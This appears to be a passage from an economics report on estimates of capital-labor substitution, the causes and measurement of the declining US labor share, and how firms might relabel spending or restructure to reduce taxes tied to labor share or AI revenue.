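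Actual US data have the same ambiguity. In *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, Young (2025) reports that capital per unit of labor in the private sector grew 1.7% a year from 1987 to 2021, while wages relative to the price of capital grew 0.9%. Without bias, σ would be about 1.9. Young calculates that σ must be above 1.38 if neither capital nor labor became less productive over the period, and above 1.72 for the years after 2004. With a σ of 0.5, Young's equations imply that capital's productivity fell by about 0.9% a year and labor's rose by 1.6%.

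Capital could have become less productive while machines were improving because automation spread it more thinly across tasks. This is a better explanation than official statistics understating growth. At a σ of 0.5, capital's productivity fell unless TFP actually grew by 1.2% a year after 2004 instead of the measured 0.3%, and Young considers an error that large implausible.

However, B/A can also fall without any automation. In the example, it would fall by 63% if machines stayed the same and workers became 2.7 times as productive at their existing tasks. Machines would then be scarce relative to the work people could do and, with σ below 1, their owners would earn a larger share. So even a researcher who knew σ could calculate only how far technology had favored the owners of capital, not whether machines had taken over any tasks.

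### Most estimates are below 1

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 published studies. The average was 0.9 when each study counted equally, but they found that selective publication had inflated it. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so researchers who get one tend to try another method. They publish an estimate that is too high by the same amount because it looks reasonable. Gechert and colleagues calculated that positive estimates were six times as likely to be published as negative ones, and that the least precise estimates tended to be the largest.

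Correcting for publication bias alone lowers the average estimate to 0.5. A widely cited figure of 0.3 also depends on two choices Gechert and colleagues made about method. They preferred studies that compare industries instead of countries, and studies that use companies' demand for capital as well as for labor. Both choices are reasonable. For example, rich countries have both higher wages and different technology, so it is easy to confuse their effects when comparing countries. The 0.3 figure is still imprecise, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.6.

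Averaging many studies does not overcome the 1978 theorem, since each study had to assume something about technology. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that a meta-analysis can correct only problems that at least one of its studies has addressed. But the studies made many different assumptions, and a σ of 1 or more would require most of them to be wrong in the same direction.

The best-known estimate above 1 comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who in 2014 put σ at about 1.25. They compared the prices of investment goods, such as machinery, across countries and concluded that cheaper investment goods had reduced labor's share of income. This approach uses the price that matters most for automation, but equipment often gets cheaper because of the same advances that let it do new tasks, as with computers. The estimate could therefore count automation as a response to price. Gechert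 and colleagues also cite the economists Glover and Short, who found biases that had pushed the estimate up. Even if σ were 1.25, cheaper capital would explain only about three points of the example's seven-point rise in the capital share.

### From one factory to all of manufacturing

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used US census records of more than 180,000 factories instead of comparing countries. They compared factories in the same industry but in places with different wages. If σ is 0.4, a factory where wages are 10% higher uses about 4% more capital per worker, and its ratio of capital spending to labor spending is about 6% lower. In the census data, σ for a single factory was between 0.3 and 0.5.

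Wages might be high in some places because workers are more skilled or factories use different technology. Oberfield and Raval therefore also used wage differences that had other causes. For example, pleasant weather attracts people who accept lower pay, and nationwide growth in an industry such as health care raises wages in towns where it is already a large employer. These estimates ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. Comparing factories owned by the same company gave somewhat higher estimates of 0.55 to 0.65, possibly because companies set similar pay at all their sites.

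The figure for manufacturing as a whole is higher than for a single factory. When wages rise, factories with many workers have to raise their prices most, and they lose customers to more automated competitors. Manufacturing then uses more capital per worker even if no factory changes its methods. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model,

σ for the industry = (1 − h) × σ for a factory + h × demand elasticity

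The demand elasticity is the percentage of sales that a factory loses when it raises its price by 1%. The index h measures how much factories differ in their mix of capital and labor. It is 0 if they all use the same mix, and 1 if some use only capital and the rest only labor. If σ for a factory is 0.4, h is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is 2, then σ for the industry is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.56. Customers who switch between factories account for about a third of that.

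Oberfield and Raval found that h averaged about 0.1, and estimated that σ for all US manufacturing was between 0.5 and 0.7. In the 2014 version of their study, they estimated the US value at about 0.7 and found much higher values in less-developed countries, so using a single σ for many countries could be misleading.

Measuring σ this way let them calculate the bias of technical change without assuming a steady trend. This bias lowered labor's share of manufacturing income by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010, and the decline accelerated after 2000. Changes in wages and capital costs offset only part of the decline.

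This is strong evidence against the view that ordinary substitution explains the fall, at least in manufacturing. But Oberfield and Raval's "bias" includes anything that reduces demand for labor relative to capital at given prices. If a carmaker moves its most labor-intensive work to Mexico, its US factories become more capital-intensive, even though no machine has replaced a worker.

### Long-run estimates already include automation

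How long companies have to respond also matters. In the month after a pay increase, a company can do little except run its existing machines for longer. Over several years, it can replace equipment, redesign production lines and open new sites. Gechert and colleagues found that short-run estimates were about 0.4 lower than long-run ones.

Part of the long-run response is automation. For example, a factory might rent machines for $1 million a year and have 20 workers, each paid $50,000 to do a different task. Every product requires every task, so doing more of one can't make up for doing less of another. A machine could do one worker's task for $52,000 a year, which is slightly too expensive. Then wages rise by 10%, to $55,000, and the factory rents the machine. It now spends $1.052 million a year on machines and has 19 workers, so capital per worker has risen by 11%.

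The factory has automated a task, but an economist who saw only the totals would estimate σ at about 1.1 and call the change ordinary substitution. If the factory could not have switched that task to a machine, capital per worker would not have changed, and σ would have been zero.

Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022), in *Understanding Growth Through Automation*, show that the same thing can happen in a whole economy. In their model, no task can substitute for another, and tasks differ in how much capital a machine needs to do them. As machines get cheaper relative to workers, companies automate more tasks. If the machines' capital requirements follow a statistical pattern called a power law, the economy as a whole has a σ of exactly 1, and the labor share stays constant as automation continues.

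This is why σ is higher between capital and labor than between tasks. Oberfield and Raval also find that σ moves closer to 1 if the available technology responds to wages.

Substitution and automation therefore partly overlap. If higher wages lead companies to automate with machines already on the market, a calculation with a long-run σ counts this as substitution. If a new machine makes automation worthwhile at unchanged wages, the same calculation counts it as biased technical change. A legislature that wanted to tax all automation would need both amounts, but the usual split between σ and bias would give it only the second, mixed with the effects of offshoring and improvements in workers' skills.

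Automation can also distort the estimate of σ. In Martinez's model, σ is below 1, so cheaper capital should raise the labor share. But automation gives capital more weight in the production function, which lowers the labor share. An economist who assumed that the weights were fixed could mistake this fall for evidence that σ is above 1. In the model, though, the labor share falls when the most automated companies automate further, and rises when the least automated ones catch up.

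### What economists assume to get an answer

Since the usual data fit many values of σ, every estimate relies on a further assumption. One option is to assume that technology changes smoothly. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman argued in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (2010) that economists can then estimate σ and the bias of technical change together. Their method fits the production function and companies' demand for capital and labor at the same time, and measures all quantities relative to a common starting point. It recovered the correct values from simulated data.

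Stewart and Li tried this approach on Canadian data for 1961–2012, which a single agency had compiled on a consistent basis. They assumed that the productivity of capital and the productivity of labor each changed smoothly, at a rate that could rise or fall over time. They found several competing solutions, none of which gave a convincing account of both σ and technical change. Earlier studies had obtained clearer results with this method for the United States and the euro area. But the method assumes smooth progress, which fits automation poorly because automation may come in bursts, when a technology such as the industrial robot or the language model becomes good enough to use.

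Young instead assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labor and purchased inputs are unrelated to one another, and estimates a σ between capital and labor of about 0.5 across 61 US industries. Young calls this assumption "heroic", and it fits automation especially poorly, because automation should lower capital's measured productivity and raise labor's at the same time. Young's model allows such trade-offs only with a delay. When Young kept σ fixed and let the unexpected changes be related, the other results were very similar, but Young notes that this does not prove the assumption is correct.

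Young also estimated how much of TFP growth came from these trade-offs between capital's and labor's productivity, which automation could explain. In the model that fits the data best, these trade-offs account for about a sixth of TFP growth, or at most a third. In the model that fits second best, they could account for all of it. The two models differ mainly in how easily companies can replace purchased materials and services with their own capital and labor. So even with σ close to 0.5, automation's possible share of productivity growth varies about sixfold.

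Oberfield and Raval's method needs a weaker assumption, that the weather and the growth of other industries affect a factory's choice of machines only through wages. Using price differences that have an outside cause is the most convincing way to estimate σ, because researchers can test it. Oberfield and Raval got similar estimates from several unrelated causes of wage differences, which would be unlikely if each had a serious flaw. However, combining the estimates across factories still requires a model of how customers respond to prices, and the result covers only manufacturing.

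Records of tasks can show whether a fall in B/A came from machines taking over work or from workers improving at it, though they do not reveal σ. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's answers for this purpose, a step they call their "heroic measurement". Martinez instead combined census data on people's occupations with a US government database of what each occupation involves. The resulting model produces more than half of the decline in manufacturing's labor share between 1972 and 2010. These records are better evidence than ChatGPT's answers, but a task can also disappear from American jobs because a company moved it abroad.

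### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful study would combine an outside change in prices with a record of tasks. Suppose a government subsidizes equipment, but only for companies in certain regions. The subsidy makes machines cheaper without changing what they can do. If researchers recorded which tasks machines did at each company before and after, they could separate three changes:

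- Extra automation at subsidized companies, compared with similar companies elsewhere, would be a response to price.
- Automation at companies whose prices had not changed would be due to new technology.
- Extra machines at companies where people still did all the same tasks would not be automation at all.

Such a study would answer the question for those companies and that period. A national figure would still require a model, because subsidized companies take business from others. Researchers would also have to repeat the study as technology changed, because the σ of a factory choosing between welders and robots is little help in estimating the σ of a law firm choosing between paralegals and a language model.

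The estimates by Demirer and colleagues for AI coding tools and by Bontadini and colleagues for software are also below 1, but they don't measure the σ between capital and labor for the whole economy.

AI makes the problem harder because its price and its abilities change together. If a company replaces some of its staff after the release of a cheaper and more capable model, the company's accounts do not show whether it would have done so at the old price. A change in price with no change in ability would be much more informative. A chip shortage could cause one, and so could a token tax in one state but not its neighbors.

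## Does the falling labor share measure automation?

Most ways of measuring automation need facts that nobody collects regularly, such as who does each task or why a machine became cheaper. The labor share doesn't need these facts, and BLS publishes it every quarter in a series that goes back to 1947. A single company can hardly move it. If one shifted $100 million from wages to profit, the labor share of a $30 trillion economy would fall by 0.0003 percentage points. In Restrepo's theory, the labor share also falls at any company where a machine takes over people's work.

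The fall in the US labor share doesn't measure how much income automation has moved to the owners of capital, because automation doesn't reliably lower the national share and other factors have lowered it substantially.

### Why one official figure is 52.7% and another 49.6%

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share at 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. BLS announced the previous low in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The labor share averaged 62.4% in the 1980s, 61.7% in the 1990s and 55.5% since 2020, according to S&P Global (2026).

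News reports also give a lower figure, which is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (GDI), the total income earned from production. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) credits the figure to the Commerce Department, which includes BEA. GDI should equal GDP, but statisticians calculate the two from different records. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) treats them as the same, which makes little practical difference. In BEA's annual series, *Shares of gross domestic income*, employees received 49.5% in 1929 and 50.9% in 2025.

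The BLS and BEA figures use different numerators and denominators. BLS covers only nonfarm businesses and includes in labor income an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working. BEA divides only employees' pay by the income of the whole economy. That total includes sales taxes, all the income of the self-employed, and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, all of which lower the share. It also includes government agencies, whose measured output is mostly pay, and this raises the share.

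Reports often call both figures workers' share of "national income". EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), for example, uses the phrase for the 52.8% figure. A law that used it without naming a data series would leave about three percentage points open to dispute, or more than $900 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

### Accounting choices that change the decline

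BLS estimates the labor income of self-employed people by assuming they earn as much per hour as employees. Suppose an economy has $100 billion of income, employees earn $50 billion of it, and self-employed people work a tenth as many hours as employees. BLS would count $5 billion of self-employed income as labor income, for a labor share of 55%. If the self-employed receive $8 billion, the other $3 billion counts as capital income. If law firm partners then have a good year, which raises self-employed income to $12 billion and total income to $104 billion, the labor share falls to 53%, although the extra money is mostly pay for the partners' own work.

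In their 2013 article "The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share", the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated that the treatment of self-employment accounted for about a third of the decline in the official series. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third to a related cause, business owners whose pay appears in the accounts as profit, according to Jared Bernstein's blog post *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*

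The treatment of software and research matters even more. BEA began counting software as investment in 1999 and added research and artistic works such as films in 2013. Suppose a company sells $10 million of services, buys nothing from other companies and pays $7 million in wages, including $2 million to programmers who write software that the company will use for years. Under the old rules, its value added is $10 million and its labor share is 70%. The current rules also count the software as a $2 million investment, which raises value added to $12 million and lowers the labor share to 58%.

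In "Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital" (2020), the economists Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng calculated about 90 years of US labor shares with and without counting software, research and artistic works as investment. They found that counting them as investment explains the whole decline, since the labor share has no downward trend otherwise.

This does not make the decline in the labor share an illusion, because companies do invest far more in software and research than they used to, and that investment earns income. But Koh and colleagues point out that the accounts assign all the added income to capital, even though some of it may go to the people who did the research. Besides software that automates tasks such as processing invoices, the added capital also includes drug patents and films, which replaced no workers.

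Software becomes obsolete quickly, so more of today's income goes to replacing old capital, leaving less for anyone to spend. Suppose employees' share of total income falls from 58% to 50%, while depreciation rises from 13% to 17%. After subtracting depreciation from total income, employees' share falls from 58/87, or 66.7%, to 50/83, or 60.2%, a decline of 6.4 points instead of 8.

Housing affects the GDI figure in particular. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounted for nearly all of the long-run rise in capital's share of income after depreciation in large rich countries. ITIF makes a similar objection to recent alarm about the labor share, noting that US rental income rose by 92% between 2015 and 2026, while wages rose by 68%. This is a fair criticism of the 49.6% GDI figure, but it applies less to the BLS figure, which excludes the rent that homeowners are counted as paying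 themselves and has also reached a record low.

### Other causes of the decline

There is good evidence that automation has contributed to the fall in the labor share. Eden and Gaggl traced about half of the US decline to cheaper information technology, and Restrepo reports a similar figure for robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. But researchers have found comparable or larger effects for several other causes.

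One explanation for the falling labor share is that equipment in general became cheaper. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of a global decline of five percentage points to the falling price of investment goods. This works only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is above 1. Most estimates are lower, so this is now one of the weaker explanations.

David Autor and coauthors instead emphasized the growth of dominant companies. Their 2020 article, "The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms", used US census records from 1982 to 2012 to separate changes inside companies from shifts of business between them. Suppose a dominant company has a labor share of 40% and its competitors have labor shares of 70%. If the dominant company grows from 20% to 40% of the industry's value added, the industry's labor share falls from 64% to 58%, even though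 no company has changed how it works. Autor and coauthors found that such shifts explained most of the decline, and that labor shares fell furthest in the industries where sales became most concentrated.

This result is compatible with automation. Automating first may both lower a company's labor share and win it customers. The French manufacturers that adopted robots grew partly by taking business from competitors.

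A markup is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. In "The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger used the accounts of publicly traded US companies to estimate that the average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. If nothing else changed, that rise would reduce labor's share of sales to 1.21/1.61 of its old level, a drop of 25%. The BLS labor share is only 16% below its 1980s average. But the markup estimate depends heavily on which costs are assumed to rise with output, and economists who also counted marketing and management among those costs found a much smaller increase.

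Simcha Barkai approached the same question by splitting non-labor income in two. In "Declining Labor and Capital Shares" (2020), Barkai calculated

pure profit = value added − wages − production taxes − (required rate of return × capital)

with the required rate including an allowance for depreciation. Between 1984 and 2014, the labor share of US nonfinancial corporations fell by about 7 percentage points. The share that paid for capital also fell by about 7 points, while pure profit rose by more than 13. If machines had taken workers' income, one would expect payments for machines to have risen.

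Barkai's finding is strong evidence against treating the whole decline as the earnings of machines, but it does not rule out automation as a cause. When the parcel depot replaced $300,000 of wages with a $200,000 machine, the remaining $100,000 became profit. Some measured profit may also be a return on investments that the accounts leave out, such as training. The finding does show that a tax on machinery would miss much of the income that workers no longer receive. Corporate profits rose from 6% of GDI in 1980 to nearly 12% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

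Trade may also have lowered the labor share. Elsby and colleagues compared US industries between 1987 and 2011 and found that growing import competition could account for 3.3 percentage points of a 3.9-point fall in payroll's share of income. The comparison is only suggestive, because industries that can move work abroad may also be easier to automate.

Workers may also have lost bargaining power. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 how much extra pay Americans received because they had a union, a large employer or a job in a high-paying industry. This extra pay fell from 12% of nonfinancial corporations' value added in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s, a loss nearly as large as the whole decline in the labor share that Barkai measured in the same sector. Cauvel and Pacitti argue in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share* (2021) that trade,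 technology and market concentration lower the labor share mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power, which they measure by how much worse off a worker would be after losing a job.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policy decisions and gives technology almost no role. Traina's research on US manufacturing is hard to reconcile with that view. Between 1972 and 2014, the revenue from an additional worker grew faster and faster while wage growth stayed steady, which suggests that employers gained power over pay. That power was strongly correlated with information technology and with indirect measures of automation. An employer that could replace a worker with a machine can offer lower pay even if it never buys the machine.

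### Why the explanations add up to several times the decline

Taken at face value, cheaper investment goods explain 50% of the labor share's decline, imports 85%, lost bargaining power about 90%, and the accounting treatment of software and research 100%. These add up to 325%, before counting automation, dominant companies or markups. The studies cover different years and sectors, so the exact sum means little, but the excess over 100% is too large to ignore. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2021) concludes that the research collectively explains the decline "many times over", and warns about the pitfalls of comparing industries, companies or places at a single point in time.

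Suppose an economy has two equally large industries, furniture and catering. The labor share falls by ten percentage points in furniture and stays the same in catering, so the national share falls by five. Furniture makers have bought more robots than caterers and have also faced more imports. An economist who compares the industries by their use of robots would attribute all five points to automation, while one who compares them by their exposure to imports would attribute all five to trade. Both calculations describe the industries correctly, but the amounts they attribute to automation and trade add up to ten points, twice the actual fall.

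Studies can also measure different steps of a single process. *Welfare gains from technology substantially reduced by tech-driven rise in market power* (Horwich, 2026) describes research in which new technology since 1980 raised productivity mostly at a few leading companies. Those companies then charged much higher markups, while the cost of the technology kept new competitors out. One researcher could attribute the resulting fall in the labor share to technology, another to dominant companies and a third to markups.

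Even studies of the same sector disagree about why the labor share fell. Velasquez (2023), in *Production Technology, Market Power, and the Decline of the Labor Share*, attributes at least three-quarters of the decline in US manufacturing to rising markups, while Oberfield and Raval attribute the decline to technical change that favors capital. Both find that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is below 1, which rules out cheaper machines as the main cause.

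The explanations can add up to more than 100% of the fall if something else was raising the labor share at the same time. For example, two causes could each lower it by four points while new kinds of work raised it by three, for a net fall of five. But for the four explanations above to be fully correct and independent, other forces would have had to raise the labor share by more than twice the observed fall, and nobody has found forces that strong. The estimate that automation explains about half the fall is among the more credible because it allows for markups and concentration. It still can't be treated as automation's separate contribution, since trade or bargaining power may explain part of the same half.

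### The fall since the pandemic

The labor share of US nonfarm business fell sharply from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, was fairly stable for a decade after the Great Recession, and has been falling again since the pandemic. The recent decline is a useful test because it overlaps with the arrival of generative AI. In the Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei compared detailed industries from 2019 to 2025 and found that the decline was broad. They also judge that it holds under different definitions of income and different treatments of depreciation and self-employment.

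They then assessed two possible causes, technological change and companies' market power. Technology partly explains the decline across industries. They found less evidence that market power rose on its own, but did not rule out that technology increased it.

This makes the technological explanation more likely, but it does not isolate automation. New technology can also lower an industry's labor share by helping its largest companies grow, without replacing any workers. Comparing industries can explain why the labor share fell more in some than in others, but not any decline they all shared. That shared decline could be large, because the labor share fell in so many industries.

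The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) finds that the labor share settled 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. The bank's economists see nothing new in this pattern, since the labor share rose and fell much as it had in earlier business cycles. They divided the economy into 14 sectors to test whether spending had moved to industries that pay out less of their income in wages. Changes within sectors explained the entire fall in the payroll share, as they had after the previous two recessions.

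The timing of the decline limits how much AI can have contributed to it. In BEA's current figures, employees' share of GDI fell 1.3 points between 2021 and 2022, from 53.0% to 51.7%, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The share fell another 0.8 points over the next three years. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, also sees a shift in the share's level between the years before and after the pandemic, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026).

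In a $30 trillion economy, one percentage point of the labor share is $300 billion a year, or the pay of three million people who each earn $100,000. If AI had displaced that many people without creating other work for them, the job losses should be visible in employment data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only small and mixed effects on the labor market. They also think the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, agrees about productivity (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

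The steep fall in 2026 is harder to interpret. The labor share was 49.6% in the third quarter, 1.3 points below the 2025 average, which is a larger drop than in the previous three years combined. BLS reports that over the year to that quarter, output per hour in nonfarm business rose by 2.4%, hourly pay after inflation by only 0.7%, and hours worked by 0.2%. Profits increased by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Businesses were therefore selling more and keeping more of the revenue without cutting total hours.

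AI could have contributed to the fall in the labor share without automating jobs. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that data centers use enormous amounts of capital and few workers, and that spending on them crowds out factories and housing, which would have employed more people. This would lower the demand for labor. Axios reports that some researchers think AI is already squeezing pay. On present evidence, AI's automation of work explains little of the decline up to 2025, but the AI boom as a whole may explain a noticeable part of the fall in 2026.

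### Automation can spread while the labor share stays the same

The labor share can also stay flat while automation increases. According to the New York Fed, it stayed near 63% for most of the second half of the 20th century. Yet by Jones and Tonetti's rough count, the share of tasks done by machines more than doubled between 1950 and 2000. Even if that count is far off, tractors, telephone exchanges and computers clearly took over a great deal of work in those decades.

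The labor share held up partly because, by Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, new tasks for people almost fully offset displacement before 1987. It also held up because machines keep getting cheaper after they take over a task. Suppose a company spends $600 on workers and $400 on machines, and charges customers only what it spends. Its labor share is 60%. It then automates a task, which moves $50 of spending from workers to machines, and the labor share falls to 55%. If cheaper machines later cut its machine spending from $450 to $367, the labor share returns to 60%, even though machines do more of the work than before and customers pay less.

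The labor share was fairly stable for most of the 20th century, so a dividend tied to it would have paid nothing for most of that time, however much automation added to output. The labor share was also fairly stable in the 2010s, which makes that decade hard to interpret for the same reason. The Boston Fed's *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains* suggests that some causes of the earlier decline had largely run their course, but the labor share would have looked the same if automation had continued at the same pace while something else offset it.

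### Using the labor share as a trigger

Lawmakers can write a law that responds to a falling labor share without knowing why it is falling. It doesn't matter whether robots, markups or imports are responsible if the aim is to share income more widely whenever less of it goes to workers, or to protect tax revenue. A government that relies on payroll and income taxes loses part of its tax base whenever employees' share of income falls, so the law could then shift some of the burden to consumption or capital.

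Revisions make the labor share difficult to use in practice. Suppose a law paid every adult a dividend for each quarter in which the BLS labor share was below 54%. The first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1%, as Indeed Hiring Lab reported, so no dividend would have been paid. By August, BLS had lowered the figure to 53.7%, according to GDN Online, which would have entitled every adult to a payment. Annual figures change too. In October 2023, BEA put employees' share of GDI in 2022 at 52.2%, but it now puts it at 51.7%, a difference of about $130 billion.

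The business cycle causes a worse problem. The New York Fed finds that the labor share usually rises in a recession and falls in the recovery, because profits at first shrink faster than pay and then rebound. In 2020, when millions of Americans lost their jobs, employees' share of GDI rose from 53.4% to 54.6%. A labor-share trigger could stop payments just as unemployment surged and restart them once people were back at work. The Casar bill's unemployment trigger starts payments when unemployment rises and stops them when it falls, which suits a program for people who have lost jobs. A labor-share trigger is a better fit for a program that divides income between workers and owners.

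The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of series. Today's labor share of 52.7% is 9.7 percentage points below the 1980s average but 2.8 points below the average since 2020. If payments were proportional to the gap, using the later benchmark would make them less than a third as large. Economists cannot determine which decade had the right labor share, so legislators would have to choose the benchmark.

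A workable trigger would use a multi-year average of one named series, calculated only after the main revisions. Payments would increase the further the average fell below the threshold, so that a revision of a few tenths of a point would not switch the whole program on or off. Averaging would make the trigger slow to respond, which is acceptable for a lasting change in who receives income but not for a sudden wave of layoffs. With these precautions, the labor share would be a reasonable trigger for broad income sharing, but a poor one for compensating people replaced by machines, because it could rise while they were losing work and fall for unrelated reasons.

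### Evidence that could separate the causes

More years of the national series would not settle the dispute, because every cause lowers the same number. The causes do differ in what happens inside companies:

| Cause | What changes first | What stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Machines do tasks that employees used to do | Pay for the remaining jobs |
| Dominant companies | Customers move to companies with low labor shares | Each company's own labor share |
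| Higher markups | Prices rise relative to costs | Who does each task |
| Offshoring | The company imports what its employees used to make | What its machines do |
| Weaker bargaining power | Pay falls relative to what workers add to revenue | Who does each task |

Researchers need to test these causes together, on the same companies. *Disentangling Various Explanations for the Declining Labor Share* (2025) attempts this with millions of company records from France, Germany, Hungary, Sweden and South Korea. It includes technology, intangible assets such as software, market power and globalization in one framework, so the same change isn't fully attributed to two causes. But it measures technology by spending on research and development. The parcel depot did no research when it bought its label reader, so the study would miss the automation there and might attribute the change to something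 else.

A better study would add records of the machines and AI services that each company bought, the tasks these took over, and the dates. The dates could show whether companies became dominant before or after they automated. Researchers would also need events that changed one cause but not the others, such as a new tariff or a court ruling that broke up a cartel. For AI, the most direct test would compare companies that adopted it with similar companies in the same industry that did not. If AI is replacing labor, the adopters' labor shares should fall further, and the difference should appear only after they start using it.

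## How firms could change a number they are taxed on

A government could use the national labor share to decide when a tax starts. A single company can hardly move that figure and gains nothing by trying. But to work out what each company owes, the government needs a figure for each company, and a company taxed on its own figure has a reason to change it.

To lower the number it is taxed on, a company might keep employees it would otherwise have replaced, which may be what the legislature wanted. But it can also rewrite a contract, rename an expense or move a date while the same people and machines go on doing the same work.

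### Renting the machines, outsourcing the staff

A company can raise its measured labor share by selling its machines and renting them back. Suppose a company has sales of 100 and buys nothing from other companies. It pays wages of 30, earns 40 on its machines and makes 30 in pure profit, so its value added is 100 and its labor share is 30%. If it sells the machines to a leasing company and rents them back for 40 a year, the rent counts as a purchase from another company. Its value added falls to 60 and its labor share rises to 50%, although nobody's work has changed.

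Outsourcing instead lowers a company's labor share. If the original company transfers employees who earn 20 to a staffing agency, and the agency charges 20 for their work, the company's value added falls to 80 and its wages to 10. Its labor share drops to 12.5%, which a tax official could easily mistake for large-scale automation.

| | Owns machines, employs staff | Rents the machines | Outsources some staff |
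|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Wages | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Labor share | 30% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Labor share of company and supplier together | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Renting the machines would reduce the original company's bill under a tax on low labor shares. Suppose the tax is 10% of any non-labor income above half of value added. At first the company has non-labor income of 70, which is 20 above the limit, so it owes 2. Once it rents the machines, its non-labor income is 30, exactly half of its value added, and it owes nothing. The leasing company owes the 2 instead, unless it is abroad. The leasing company could also avoid the tax by merging with a cleaning company that pays wages of 40 and makes no profit, because the merged company would have a labor share of 50%.

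An auditor would need the lease and the supplier's invoices to catch this. The best countermeasure is to add payments for rented machines and AI services back to the customer's value added, and to count payments for agency staff as wages. This is easy for a plain lease but much harder for a courier's fee, which covers both a driver and a van, or a cloud bill that combines AI with file storage.

### What Chinese companies did to qualify for a tax cut

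Governments have long dealt with companies that reclassify spending for tax reasons. One of the best-measured cases involves a Chinese program called InnoCom. From 2008, a company could pay corporate tax at 15% instead of 25% if its research spending reached a set percentage of its sales. The threshold was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the program in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, using the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year.

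A threshold like this makes a small change in one number very valuable. A large company with sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million could raise its research spending from 29 million yuan to 30 million and cut its tax bill by about 10 million. (It also had to apply, pass an audit and meet conditions on its products and staff.)

Companies clustered at the threshold for their own size and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned companies, which had their own tax breaks until 2008, did not cluster before that year but clustered clearly at 3% afterward. In 2011, among companies close enough to a threshold to respond, the program raised reported research by about 25% for large companies, 17% for medium-sized ones and 10% for small ones.

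Part of the increase came from relabeling other spending as research. Chinese accounting rules list research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries and business travel. At the threshold, large companies' other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Using a model of companies' choices, Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabeled spending. They acknowledge that some of the drop could instead have come from companies actually moving money into research, or starting to record research they had previously left out.

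A company could also have reached the threshold by understating its sales, since the test was research spending as a share of sales. Chen and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. Under China's value-added tax, the tax office has records of the invoices between a company and its business partners, so a false sales figure would conflict with the partners' records. Managers may also have wanted to report high sales, because their superiors judged them by sales.

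Companies changed what they reported as research spending, which only they could observe, but left alone their sales figures, which outsiders also recorded. Under an automation tax, they could change their reported spending on automation in the same way, because a company decides for itself whether a new machine replaces people or helps them. Revenue from AI sales would be harder to change, because every dollar of it is also a customer's expense.

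The 24.2% does not predict what would happen in the United States, because tax enforcement differs and the Chinese program rewarded companies for reporting more research, while an automation tax would reward them for reporting less automation. But Chen and colleagues found that when relabeling is common, a program that covers few companies can encourage real research at a lower cost than a credit open to all, because the tax office can inspect each company more closely. That favors taxing a small number of AI developers over taxing every business that uses AI.

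Sharp thresholds are also easy to avoid. Senator Sanders's plan to take half the stock of AI companies would apply to those with annual AI revenue of at least $200 million, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The owners of a company with $199 million would keep all their stock, so owners near the threshold would have a strong incentive to delay a few sales or split the business in two. To prevent this, the law could combine the revenue of companies under common ownership and phase in the transfer as revenue grows. The auditor would need ownership records and several years of sales records.

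### Redefining tokens and bundling AI with other products

A company that owes a fixed charge per token can lower its bill by making its tokens longer, so that the same text uses fewer of them. The Casar bill guards against this by taxing the higher of two amounts, one based on token value and the other on AI revenue. To check what the company owes, an auditor would need the usage logs behind its customer bills and the prices that unrelated customers pay for the same model.

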